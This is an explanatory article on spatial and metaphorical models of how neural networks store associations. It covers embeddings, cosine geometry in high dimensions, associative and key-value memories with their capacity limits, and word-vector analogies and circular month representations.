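# Spatial and metaphorical models of how neural networks organise learned associations

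## What a network learns, and what "near" and "stored" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Nobody writes associations into the network by hand or can read them off a list of its weights, so people who explain what it has learned use spatial terms. They say that related ideas lie near one another or form clusters, or that the network stores them and looks them up. Such a statement may be a loose image, an exact mathematical model or a report of a measurement, and the wording often doesn't show which.

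### From a sentence to changed weights

Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris". A tokenizer, a separate program, cuts the sentence into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation) and replaces each with an integer that serves only as an address. In *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, Svozil (2025) gives the example of token 7193, which is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. Each address points to a row of numbers in a table. The network passes these rows through a stack of layers, which mix in information from earlier positions in the text. It then uses the list of numbers that the last layer produces at the word "is" to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

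If a network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02 after "The capital of France is", the training procedure scores the prediction by the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 3.9. A probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.7, and certainty 0. The procedure then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the score, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. The next time the same words appear, the network gives "Paris" a slightly higher probability. Over an enormous body of text, such steps build up an association, a learned link by which one input makes a particular output or internal state more likely.

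The easiest way for a network to predict "Paris" is to use co-occurrence, because "France", "capital" and "Paris" appear together in the training data, but learning this pattern is less than knowing a fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used two ratios to distinguish them. The first divides the probability of "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" by the probability of "London" after the same phrase. The second divides that probability of "Paris" by its probability after "The capital city of France is not". A network that has learned only co-occurrence does well on the first ratio but gets about 1 on the second, because adding "not" leaves the co-occurring words unchanged.

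Zhang and colleagues then further trained two existing models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, on facts about invented countries and cities. Plain statements of the facts produced this pattern, even when each was paraphrased ten ways. A second text conveyed each fact only indirectly (London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue; the capital of France is coloured green), so that the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones. Models trained on that text passed both tests. Both versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered every direct question correctly, but on questions that required combining two facts in sequence, the version trained on plain statements scored 38.8% and the version trained on the indirect text scored 92.5%. Twenty pairs of invented facts, added after the main training, are weak evidence of how a network first learns to link France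 with Paris, but they are enough to show that "strongly associated" does not mean "known". Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models name Toronto as the capital of Canada because Toronto appears with Canada so often.

There is better evidence on first acquisition, though it again comes from invented data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small networks from scratch on biographies of imaginary people. They tested each person's birthplace, employer and other attributes in wordings the network had not seen for that person, so that memorising an exact sentence would not help. The networks first learned general statistics, such as, in the Paris example, that the name of a city comes next. Performance then plateaued for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and the networks learned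 which attribute went with which name only after this plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the standstill to how corrections travel through attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier positions in the text. The error arises at the birthplace, but the correction must reach the part of the computation that handles the name. Until attention links the two positions, the correction spreads over irrelevant words. To test this, they gave a new network the attention patterns of one that had already passed the standstill, and the standstill disappeared.

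None of this settles what form the link takes. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly compares calling language models pattern matchers to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the drainage system. Training adjusts the weights to improve next-token prediction, and a table of entries, an arrangement of neighbouring points or a set of directions could each achieve that.

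### Weights, activations and embeddings

A claim about where Paris is in a network can concern three different objects. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 2 family puts sizes to them. According to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the model has about 2.6 billion weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Some 590 million of them make up the embedding table, with 256,128 rows, one per token, of 2,304 numbers each. The row for "Paris" is that token's embedding. (Google trained this model to match the output probabilities of a larger one instead of predicting the next token directly, which alters neither the sizes nor the distinction.)

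Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. Each of the model's 26 layers produces a list of 2,304 numbers for each token, so a five-token prompt produces 130 lists, and a different prompt produces different ones. In Svozil's example, the word "bank" has the same row in the table whether it appears beside "loan" or "river", but its activations in later layers can differ.

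The word "embedding" can refer to either weights or activations. A token's embedding is a row of weights, while the embedding of a sentence or document is an activation that the network computes from the text. "Paris is close to France" may therefore be about two rows of a table. "The network stores the capital of France in its middle layers" is about weights, and "on travel questions the model is in a different region" is about activations. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others, so even a tidy plot of activations does not show where in the weights a fact is stored.

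### Dot product, distance and cosine

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin or as the point at the arrow's tip. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the tips. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

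which leaves only the angle: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. Even in two dimensions the three can disagree about what is nearest. Compared with the vector (4, 3):

| Vector | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 7.07 | 0 |

By distance the closest is (3, 4). By cosine it is (8, 6), which points the same way and is merely twice as long.

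A network computes largely with dot products, which depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Gemma 2 uses its embedding table both to look up incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, and the score for "Paris" starts from the dot product of the last activation with the row for "Paris". Researchers who compare meanings mostly report cosines, which do not depend on length. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) justifies this choice on the ground that straight-line distance becomes unreliable in high dimensions. That reason is weaker than it looks, because for vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(x,y), so both measures rank neighbours identically. Cosines also fall in a narrow range in high dimensions.

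### Random directions in a large space

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, illustrates this crowding by generalising a peeled orange to d dimensions. A ball that loses a fraction ε of its radius keeps $(1-\varepsilon)^d$ of its volume. Removing the outer 1% of the radius leaves 97% of the volume in three dimensions, but less than a ten-billionth in 2,304 dimensions. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is therefore close to the surface. Nearly all of it is also close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Because the equator is perpendicular to the pole, almost every direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction.

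Svozil derives in a few lines how close to a right angle two random vectors typically are. Fix one vector of length 1 and draw another of length 1 at random, with all directions equally likely. If the first axis is chosen to point along the fixed vector, the cosine of the angle between the two is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.71 in the plane and 1/48, or about 0.02, in 2,304 dimensions, where the typical angle is little more than one degree away from a right angle.

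The significance of a cosine of 0.1 depends on the number of dimensions. In the plane, about 94% of random pairs of vectors have a cosine larger than this in absolute value, but in 2,304 dimensions only one or two pairs in a million do. In high dimensions, a cosine that looks negligible may therefore be strong evidence that two vectors are related.

All this holds only if the vectors scatter evenly around zero, and in real networks they may not. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states that the result holds once "dominant mean effects are removed". If every vector contains the same added component, equal in length to the rest of the vector, then unrelated pairs have cosines around 0.5 and the baseline of 0.02 is useless.

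A high-dimensional space can also hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. A space of 2,304 dimensions holds at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering in 1993 how much a small tolerance increases the count. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives their later bound, which guarantees at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/2)$ directions in d dimensions if every pairwise cosine may lie between −ε and ε. For 2,304 dimensions, that is about 100,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 10²⁰ at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.05 the formula guarantees only 18, fewer than the number of perpendicular axes, so the bound is useful only at larger tolerances. Superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, relies on these extra directions. Svozil warns that a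 geometric possibility does not prove that a trained model uses it.

### Image, model and measurement

Most readers encounter these spaces as a map. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* describes words clustering like suburbs around a big city, with the coordinates of "dog" closer to those of "cat" than to those of "chair". The map is a good explanatory image, though the article points out that the coordinates refer only to one another and not to any underlying territory. *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry* quotes the philosopher Max Black's remark that a metaphor "suppresses some details, emphasizes others". The map suppresses, for example, how many neighbours a point can have. On flat ground, at most six towns can be the same distance from a capital without any two being closer to each other than to the capital, whereas in 2,304 dimensions thousands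 can.

A mathematical model commits its user to more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes Mary Hesse's distinction between material analogies, in which two things share features, and formal ones, in which they obey the same equations, as a pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit do. Spatial models of networks are formal analogies, since nobody expects Paris and France to be physically next to each other on the chip. The parts of such a model that nobody has checked yet make it both useful and risky. Hesse called these neutral analogies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Bohr's atom, which fitted hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron. On a map, if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C, but whether learned associations obey the same rule has to be tested by experiment.

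*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares two models in this stricter sense: an associative memory, where embeddings are arbitrary keys and a weight matrix holds the links, and a geometric memory, where the arrangement of the embeddings holds them. If two items never appeared together in training, the dot product of their embeddings should be near zero in an associative memory, but should reflect how many links separate them in a geometric one.

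The third use is measurement, which can involve only modest claims about what exists inside the network. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* treats sentence embeddings as a "measurement instrument" and makes no stronger claim. The networks that produce sentence embeddings are trained on pairs of similar sentences to place them close together, so nearness in their output partly reflects that training and is little evidence about any other model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also caution that a plot of embeddings can show that some geometry exists but not how far it extends across the whole set of items, and they recommend examining the dot products themselves.

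The sentence "France and Paris are close in the model" can be an image, part of a mathematical model, or a measurement. As an image, it is true if it gives the listener a correct expectation, for instance that text about one tends to make the other more likely, and no particular number would refute it. As part of a mathematical model, its validity depends on whether the equations correctly predict cases nobody has yet examined. As a measurement, it is shorthand for the claim that at layer 12, averaged over a stated sample of texts, the activations for "France" and "Paris" have a higher cosine than those of suitable comparison pairs. The same comparison can hold at layer 12 and fail at layer 20. One reading can also be true when another is false. A weight matrix can link "France" firmly to "Paris" while the two embeddings are perpendicular, which makes the image apt even though the cosine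 between the embeddings is zero.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) states that there is no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning in these spaces. One view treats what a network has learned as entries that it looks up by a key, and another treats it as points on a map, with related things close together. A third looks for directions and curves, such as the circles for cyclic time that *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes. Sceptics argue that the measurements themselves create much of this apparent structure. These views differ on whether networks memorise by lookup or by arrangement, whether a fact has a location in the weights, whether training on one thing changes what lies near it, and whether a model contains the texts it was trained on.

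## Facts as entries looked up by a key

Nobody could work out George Washington's birth year, 1732, from his name or career. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) use this example in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* when they compare language models to databases. If a fact follows from nothing else, a network has to store it separately, and each further fact should take up more space. Nichani and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li that fit this expectation. In transformers, the networks behind most language models, the quantity of synthetic facts stored grew almost in proportion to the number of weights. The case for treating facts as entries is stronger because an ordinary weight matrix can store them that way, and training can produce such a matrix.

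### A weight matrix as a memory

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace the construction to Kohonen and others in 1972. Each input has a vector k, its key, and each answer has a vector v, its value. The outer product $vk^\top$ is a grid of numbers containing every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. Multiplying a vector x by this grid gives $v(k \cdot x)$, which is the value scaled by how well x matches the key. To store n pairs, one adds up their grids:

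$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top.$$

If all keys have length 1, presenting the key $k_j$ gives

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from the other values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the one presented.

Two facts are enough to see this. Let the key for France be (1, 0) and the key for Japan (0, 1), and let the values be (0.6, 0.8) for Paris and (0.8, −0.6) for Tokyo. Then

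$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying the France key by W picks out the first column, which is exactly Paris. Now tilt the Japan key to (0.2, 0.98), so that its cosine with the France key is 0.2. The matrix built from the new keys returns (0.76, 0.68) for France, which is Paris plus 0.2 times Tokyo.

A network that picks the highest-scoring candidate still answers correctly, because the dot product of this output is 1 with Paris and 0.2 with Tokyo. Small overlaps can cause errors when several of them add to the score of the same wrong answer. Suppose the matrix stores currencies, and six countries whose keys each have a cosine of 0.2 with the France key all use the dollar. The France key then gives the dollar a score of 1.2 and the euro a score of 1, if the two values are perpendicular. Nichani and colleagues therefore assume for their simplest memory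 that no two inputs share an answer, and note that capacity can be far lower without this assumption.

Training can produce the sum without anyone designing it. Nichani and colleagues point out that one step of gradient descent (the weight adjustment described earlier) gives this matrix, up to an overall scale, if W starts at zero and the loss rewards only the dot product between the output and the right value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) extends the connection to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training example adds an outer product of a correction and the layer's input. The trained layer equals its starting weights plus the sum of these products, with the inputs as keys and the corrections as values. This identity holds whether the layer has learned separate facts or a general rule, so it can't by itself show that a network relies on lookup.

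The entries may also be probabilities. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues that multiplies each outer product by the log probability that one token follows another. Looking up a token's key then returns approximately the log probabilities of all possible next tokens, because the embeddings are nearly perpendicular. Such a matrix stores co-occurrence, which Zhang and colleagues distinguished from factual knowledge.

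### Memories as low points

An ordinary lookup table returns nothing if one digit of the key is wrong. *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that recovers a whole memory from any sufficiently large part of it. Each unit in the network is either +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of these states. The key and the value are the same pattern, and the task is to restore a damaged copy.

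Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, explain recall through an energy, a number that depends on the current state σ of all units. For stored patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^K$, one version is

$$E(\sigma) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\mu=1}^{K} (\xi^\mu \cdot \sigma)^2.$$

The network checks one unit at a time and flips it if this lowers the energy. Because there are finitely many states and every flip lowers the energy, the process must stop. With a single stored pattern of five units, the energy at the pattern is −12.5. One wrong unit reduces the overlap from 5 to 3 and raises the energy to −4.5, so the network corrects the unit. It also recovers from two wrong units, where the energy is −0.5. With three wrong units, however, it settles into the exact opposite of the pattern, which was never stored but also has an energy of −12.5 because the formula squares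 the overlap.

A low point's basin is the set of states from which the network descends to it. Krotov and colleagues compare recall to a ball rolling downhill, and learning to the shaping of the landscape. The ball ends at the stored pattern nearest to its start only if the memory isn't too full. In a network of D units with K random patterns, the right pattern pushes each unit with a signal of about D, while the others together add noise with a typical size of $\sqrt{KD}$. At K = 0.14D, the noise is 37% of the signal, enough to flip about four units in a thousand at the first step. That value of K is roughly the limit for Hopfield's network. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, credit this result to a 1985 calculation by Amit and colleagues.

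A steeper energy function lets a network store many more patterns. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield replaced the sum of squared overlaps between the network's state and the stored patterns with a sum of higher powers. For error-free recall in a network of 1,000 units, their formula gives about 72 patterns with the square and 24,000 with the cube. As the power increases, the pattern with the largest overlap dominates the sum, and recall becomes more like selecting a single entry.

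Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which he introduced in 1988 at NASA's Ames Research Center, achieves a similar tolerance with addresses and counters. An address might be a string of 1,000 bits. No machine could provide a location for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, so the memory has a limited number of locations at fixed addresses scattered among them. Each location has a counter for every bit of a stored word. To write a word, the memory selects every location whose address differs from the given one by no more than a set number of bits, then raises each of their counters for a 1 and lowers it for a 0. To read, it selects locations around the cue in the same way, adds up their counters bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever the total is positive.

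A slightly damaged address selects many of the same locations as the original address, so the stored word dominates the totals. Other words mostly cancel out, because two random 1,000-bit addresses differ in about 500 places and seldom in fewer than 450. If the cue is beyond a critical distance from the original address, it selects too few of the original locations and recall fails. Each word is spread over many locations that it shares with other words, so an "entry" in this memory has no slot of its own. Hopfield likewise reported that his network was only weakly sensitive to the failure of individual parts.

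The basin image therefore predicts that a misspelt name should bring back the complete answer as long as it stays within the basin, and that a slightly worse misspelling may bring back a different memory or a state that nobody stored. A table makes no such prediction, and in the plain linear memory the answer fades gradually as the cue gets worse. The basin image fits language models less well because, as Krotov and colleagues point out, a standard transformer gives its output after a fixed number of layers, whereas a Hopfield network runs until it settles.

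Researchers still use basins to explain what trained networks memorise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats a simplified associative memory as a set of single-layer classifiers, one for each variable. Training pushes these classifiers towards wide margins between right and wrong outputs, which forms the basins.

### Keys and values in feed-forward layers

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, act as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

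$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where x is the incoming activation, the keys $k_i$ are the rows of the first weight matrix and the values $v_i$ are the rows of the second. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike the linear memory, this layer can therefore silence a poor match completely, and training chooses the keys as well as the values. The resemblance was not new, since the original transformer paper of 2017 had already pointed it out. Geva and colleagues asked what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

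"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. For each key, the researchers ran every sentence of the training data through the model, one prefix at a time ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"), and collected the 25 prefixes with the largest coefficient $f(x \cdot k_i)$. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to descriptions of television shows.

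Patterns of wording dominated layers 1 to 9, while topics and other patterns of meaning became more common from layer 10 upwards. In a test without human judges, removing the last word of a prefix changed the coefficients less in the upper layers, which is consistent with those keys depending less on exact wording. The annotations are weaker evidence, because only one person labelled each key and the 25 strongest matches give little information about the far more numerous weak ones. Some keys also mixed patterns, such as one in layer 5 that responded to "press" both in the sense of pressing a button and in "press conference".

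Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the table of output embeddings to rank the possible next tokens, then checked whether the top token was the one that actually followed the key's strongest prefix. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some upper-layer values therefore predict what follows their key's pattern, but most showed no match in this test. In the lower layers, the comparison may fail because the activations there use a different coordinate system from the output embeddings.

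A layer's output is usually a blend of many entries, as in the linear memory with overlapping keys. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. When a single value did agree with the layer, the predicted word was often a common one such as "the" or "of". The patterns the annotators found are also rarely facts in the sense of "France has the capital Paris". Whether such facts can be located and edited in these layers is a separate question, discussed later.

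Researchers still use this reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It concludes that the keys and values already in the model are nearly as easy to interpret as the autoencoders.

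### How many facts fit

Perpendicular keys avoid interference, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. Cabannes, Bietti, Nichani and their colleagues studied what happens if the keys may overlap. They give each input and each answer a fixed random vector and change only the matrix that links them. The matrix must score the right answer above every other answer, but it need not reproduce that answer's vector exactly. Nichani and colleagues justify fixing the vectors on the grounds that many parts of a large network share them, so a memory that handles one subtask can't rearrange them for that subtask alone.

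Under these assumptions, Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of associations a d-by-d matrix can hold grows like d², apart from logarithmic factors, and therefore almost in proportion to its number of weights. Barnfield and colleagues give a short argument for the exact limit. With n stored pairs, the right answer has a score of about 1, while each wrong answer has a random score with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of n such random scores is bigger than the typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. The right answer is in danger of losing when this largest score reaches 1, which happens at

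$$d^2 = 2n \log n.$$

They then proved that, in the limit of large d and n, some matrix retrieves every pair if d² is above this threshold by any fixed percentage, and no matrix does if d² is below it by any fixed percentage. For d = 2,304, the width of the Gemma 2 model described earlier, the formula gives about 216,000 associations, nearly a hundred times as many as with perpendicular keys. A correction for finite sizes, which Barnfield and colleagues conjecture, would raise the figure to about 300,000.

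The plain sum of outer products stores fewer associations. The guarantee that Barnfield and colleagues proved for it covers about 60,000 associations at this width, because the scores of correct answers vary widely and some fall below those of competing answers. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the same optimal threshold differently, by analysing a simplified problem in which every input has its own set of competing answers. In their calculation, the best matrix gains its advantage by raising each correct answer's score just above the level that the strongest competitor reaches, and no further.

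An overloaded matrix can still rank the right answer near the top. Barnfield and colleagues also calculated the capacity under this looser requirement. If the right answer only has to be in the top 1%, and a vanishing fraction of failures is acceptable, their formula gives about 655,000 associations at the same width. Such a ranking could be useful inside a network whose later layers narrow down the candidates.

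Looking up a fact such as the capital of France requires a key with two parts, a subject and a relation. Nichani and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer in which attention picks out "France" and "capital" from irrelevant words and adds their embeddings, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to "Paris". In another version, attention also stores the facts. When they trained small transformers of many shapes on random facts, the number stored grew linearly with the total number of weights. They also proved that no memory with fixed embeddings can do much better, because it must contain enough bits to distinguish all the possible sets of facts. This bound doesn't count the embeddings, so it doesn't rule out a network that does better by training them to store part of the information.

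A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on a finite sample reaches the optimal capacity in a one-layer transformer with random embeddings. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified model with many more subjects than relations learns the relation first. At that stage, the model responds to a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Zucchet and colleagues observed a similar plateau in networks they trained on invented biographies.

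In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) use the same model, with fixed and mutually perpendicular embeddings, to compare training methods. With S subjects and R relations, ordinary gradient descent takes roughly $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, or about twice as long for 64 subjects and 16 relations. An idealised version of Muon, a newer method that evens out the sizes of the changes to a weight matrix in different directions, brings this ratio close to 1. With an idealised version of Adam, another widely used method, swapping one set of perpendicular embeddings for another can reverse the order of learning, although neither set contains information about the facts.

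### What the view predicts

Below its capacity, a memory of this kind returns every stored answer exactly, however arbitrary. Each additional fact requires more weights, about 25 per association at the threshold for a width of 2,304.

The matrix also learns nothing beyond the stored pairs. If it links France to Paris and Paris to the Seine, it does not link France to the Seine, and finding the river takes two lookups in sequence. Storing "France → Paris" does not store "Paris → France" either, because the key for Paris returns only noise if it isn't among the stored keys. That holds for random embeddings, but if the key for "French Republic" had a cosine of 0.9 with the key for "France", it would return 0.9 times Paris without any training on that name. The overlap that causes interference between unrelated facts also carries answers over to related inputs.

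Finally, the embeddings contain no information about the facts. Swapping the capitals of France and Japan in the training data would change only the matrix. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival account in which training encodes each subject's attributes in its embedding, so the same swap would change the embeddings of France and Japan.

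## Related things as points close together

Keys overlap only by chance in a memory with random keys, but on a map their overlaps reflect meaning, so most of what a network learns about "France" also applies to "French Republic". Psychologists drew such maps from people's judgements decades before engineers trained networks to produce them from text.

### Maps drawn from judgements

In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard published a method for deriving a map from a ranking of similarities. People judge how similar the items in each pair are, and a program searches for an arrangement of points that puts more similar pairs closer together. The program uses only the order of the judgements, so nobody has to decide in advance how similarity translates into distance. Twenty items form 190 pairs, but it takes only 40 numbers to place the items in a plane. If those 40 numbers reproduce the order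 of the 190 judgements, the items have some simple structure. In 19 dimensions, some arrangement fits any ranking, so a good fit would not be evidence of structure.

The method also needs a single number for each pair. If people's answers depend on which item comes first, the researcher has to merge the two answers before starting, which removes the difference between them from the data.

Peter Gärdenfors later built a theory of concepts on such spaces. The dimensions of his conceptual spaces are qualities such as temperature, weight or pitch. Points stand for objects, and a natural concept is a convex region, which contains everything between any two of its members. If two shades both count as red, so should every shade between them. Sorting each object under the nearest prototype, or typical example, produces convex regions. The boundary between two prototypes is then a straight line (a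 flat surface in higher dimensions). Each prototype's region is the overlap of the areas on its side of these boundaries, and such an overlap is always convex.

A learner with a good map needs few examples, because it can classify many new shades by how close they are to two or three known reds. A table with random keys gives no information about a case it doesn't list. The map helps only if similar items are already close together, and a network that learns from text has neither similarity judgements nor named dimensions with which to place them.

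### How word vectors get their positions

According to the distributional hypothesis, words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, "Paris" and "Rome" both appear near "mayor", "flight" and "capital". Levy and Goldberg credit this hypothesis to the linguist Zellig Harris in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Word2vec, a shallow network that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, assigns nearby positions to words that appear in similar contexts.

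In the version that Levy and Goldberg analyse, every word has two vectors: a word vector w for its appearances in the middle of a short window of text, and a context vector c for its appearances as a neighbour. For each real pair of word and neighbour, the training procedure adds k fake pairs, in which the neighbour is a random draw from the text. The network estimates the probability that a pair is real as

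$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot c}}.$$

Suppose a pair turns up n times among the real pairs and m times among the fakes. The best estimate is n/(n + m), and the formula gives this value when $e^{w \cdot c} = n/m$. Since m is k times the number of pairings that chance alone would produce, the best dot product is

$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{\text{actual count}}{\text{count expected by chance}} - \log k.$$

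The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Suppose a text has a million pairs, with "France" as the word in 1,000 of them and "Paris" as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, they would be expected to form two pairs. If they form 100, the PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. With five fakes per real pair, the best dot product is 3.9 − log 5, or about 2.3.

Training therefore approximately factorises a table of co-occurrences by finding two sets of short vectors whose dot products are close to the values in the cells. Levy and Goldberg's table for English Wikipedia had 189,533 words along each side and nearly 36 billion cells. Two sets of 500-number vectors summarise it with about 190 million numbers. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough to set every dot product independently. With five fake pairs for each real one, the trained vectors missed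 the best possible value of the training objective by 39% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000.

Showing that similar words end up close together takes a further step. If two words have identical rows in the table, and the dot products match the table exactly, the difference between their word vectors must be perpendicular to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, that difference must be zero, so the two words share a point. Real words have rows that are only similar, and Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that training gives such words a large dot product. The same table also allows different distances between the words, a problem discussed in a later section.

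Words can be related in two ways. "Coffee" and "drink" appear together, so the word vector of one has a large dot product with the context vector of the other. "Coffee" and "tea" can replace each other in many sentences, so their word vectors are similar. Researchers usually keep only the word vectors, so a map made from them mainly shows which words can replace each other.

Some theories also link direct co-occurrence to distance. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that one vector of about 300 numbers per word is enough for dot products to approximate the PMI. According to *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as a related co-occurrence score rises, if the vectors reproduce the table exactly.

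### Arithmetic with words

Word2vec became famous for analogies. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen". The standard test contains 19,544 analogy questions, including some on plurals ("hand" is to "hands" as "rat" is to "rats").

Much of the early success on word analogies came from a scoring rule that barred the three question words from being the answer. The point for king − man + woman differs from "king" only by the step from "man" to "woman", which is often short compared with the distances between other words. Without the rule, the nearest word is often "king". With the rule, the answer can be "queen" because it is a close neighbour of "king", even if the step points in a useless direction. Similarly, a program asked to complete "hand is to hands as rat is to..." might answer "rats" by ignoring the first two words and returning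 the nearest neighbour of "rat". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, argued that the method does not separate consistent steps from this closeness between words, and proposed simple baselines for comparison.

The steps are not wholly an artefact, however. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of where the steps come from. They describe each word by a list of attributes with values of +1 or −1. With the attributes "royal" and "female", the four words are king (1, −1), man (−1, −1), woman (−1, 1) and queen (1, 1), and king − man + woman gives exactly (1, 1). They then assume that each attribute independently affects which words a word appears with. The ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is therefore a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm, the pointwise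 mutual information (PMI), is a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors that factorise such a sum depend linearly on the attributes, so any analogy that holds for the attributes also holds for the vectors.

Korchinski and colleagues found support for this in Wikipedia text, where vectors built from the logarithm solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratio. They counted an analogy as solved only if the right answer was the nearest word in the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question. The theory also explains an earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers delete the co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the data. Thousands of other words still distinguish royal from common and male from female.

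### Why the months form a circle

Attributes with two values produce parallelograms. For properties that vary continuously, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives other shapes from the same kind of table. It starts from the observation that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, and it uses a 2025 result by Karkada and colleagues on what the axes of the map represent. Each axis follows one of the table's dominant patterns, its leading eigenvectors, and the stronger the pattern, the longer the axis. If the entries of a table depend only on the interval around a cycle, these patterns are waves, in pairs of a cosine and a sine. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year and places month number m at

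$$\left(\cos \frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin \frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

up to a scale factor. This is a circle on which neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and January is opposite July. Faster waves on the remaining axes bend the circle into a rippled loop. Historical years, which do not wrap around, form an open curve, and the positions of US states vary smoothly with their positions on a real map.

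The circle does not depend on texts that mention two months together. The researchers blanked out the month-to-month entries, at most 144 of 625 million cells, in a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia. In the resulting 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information, because "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

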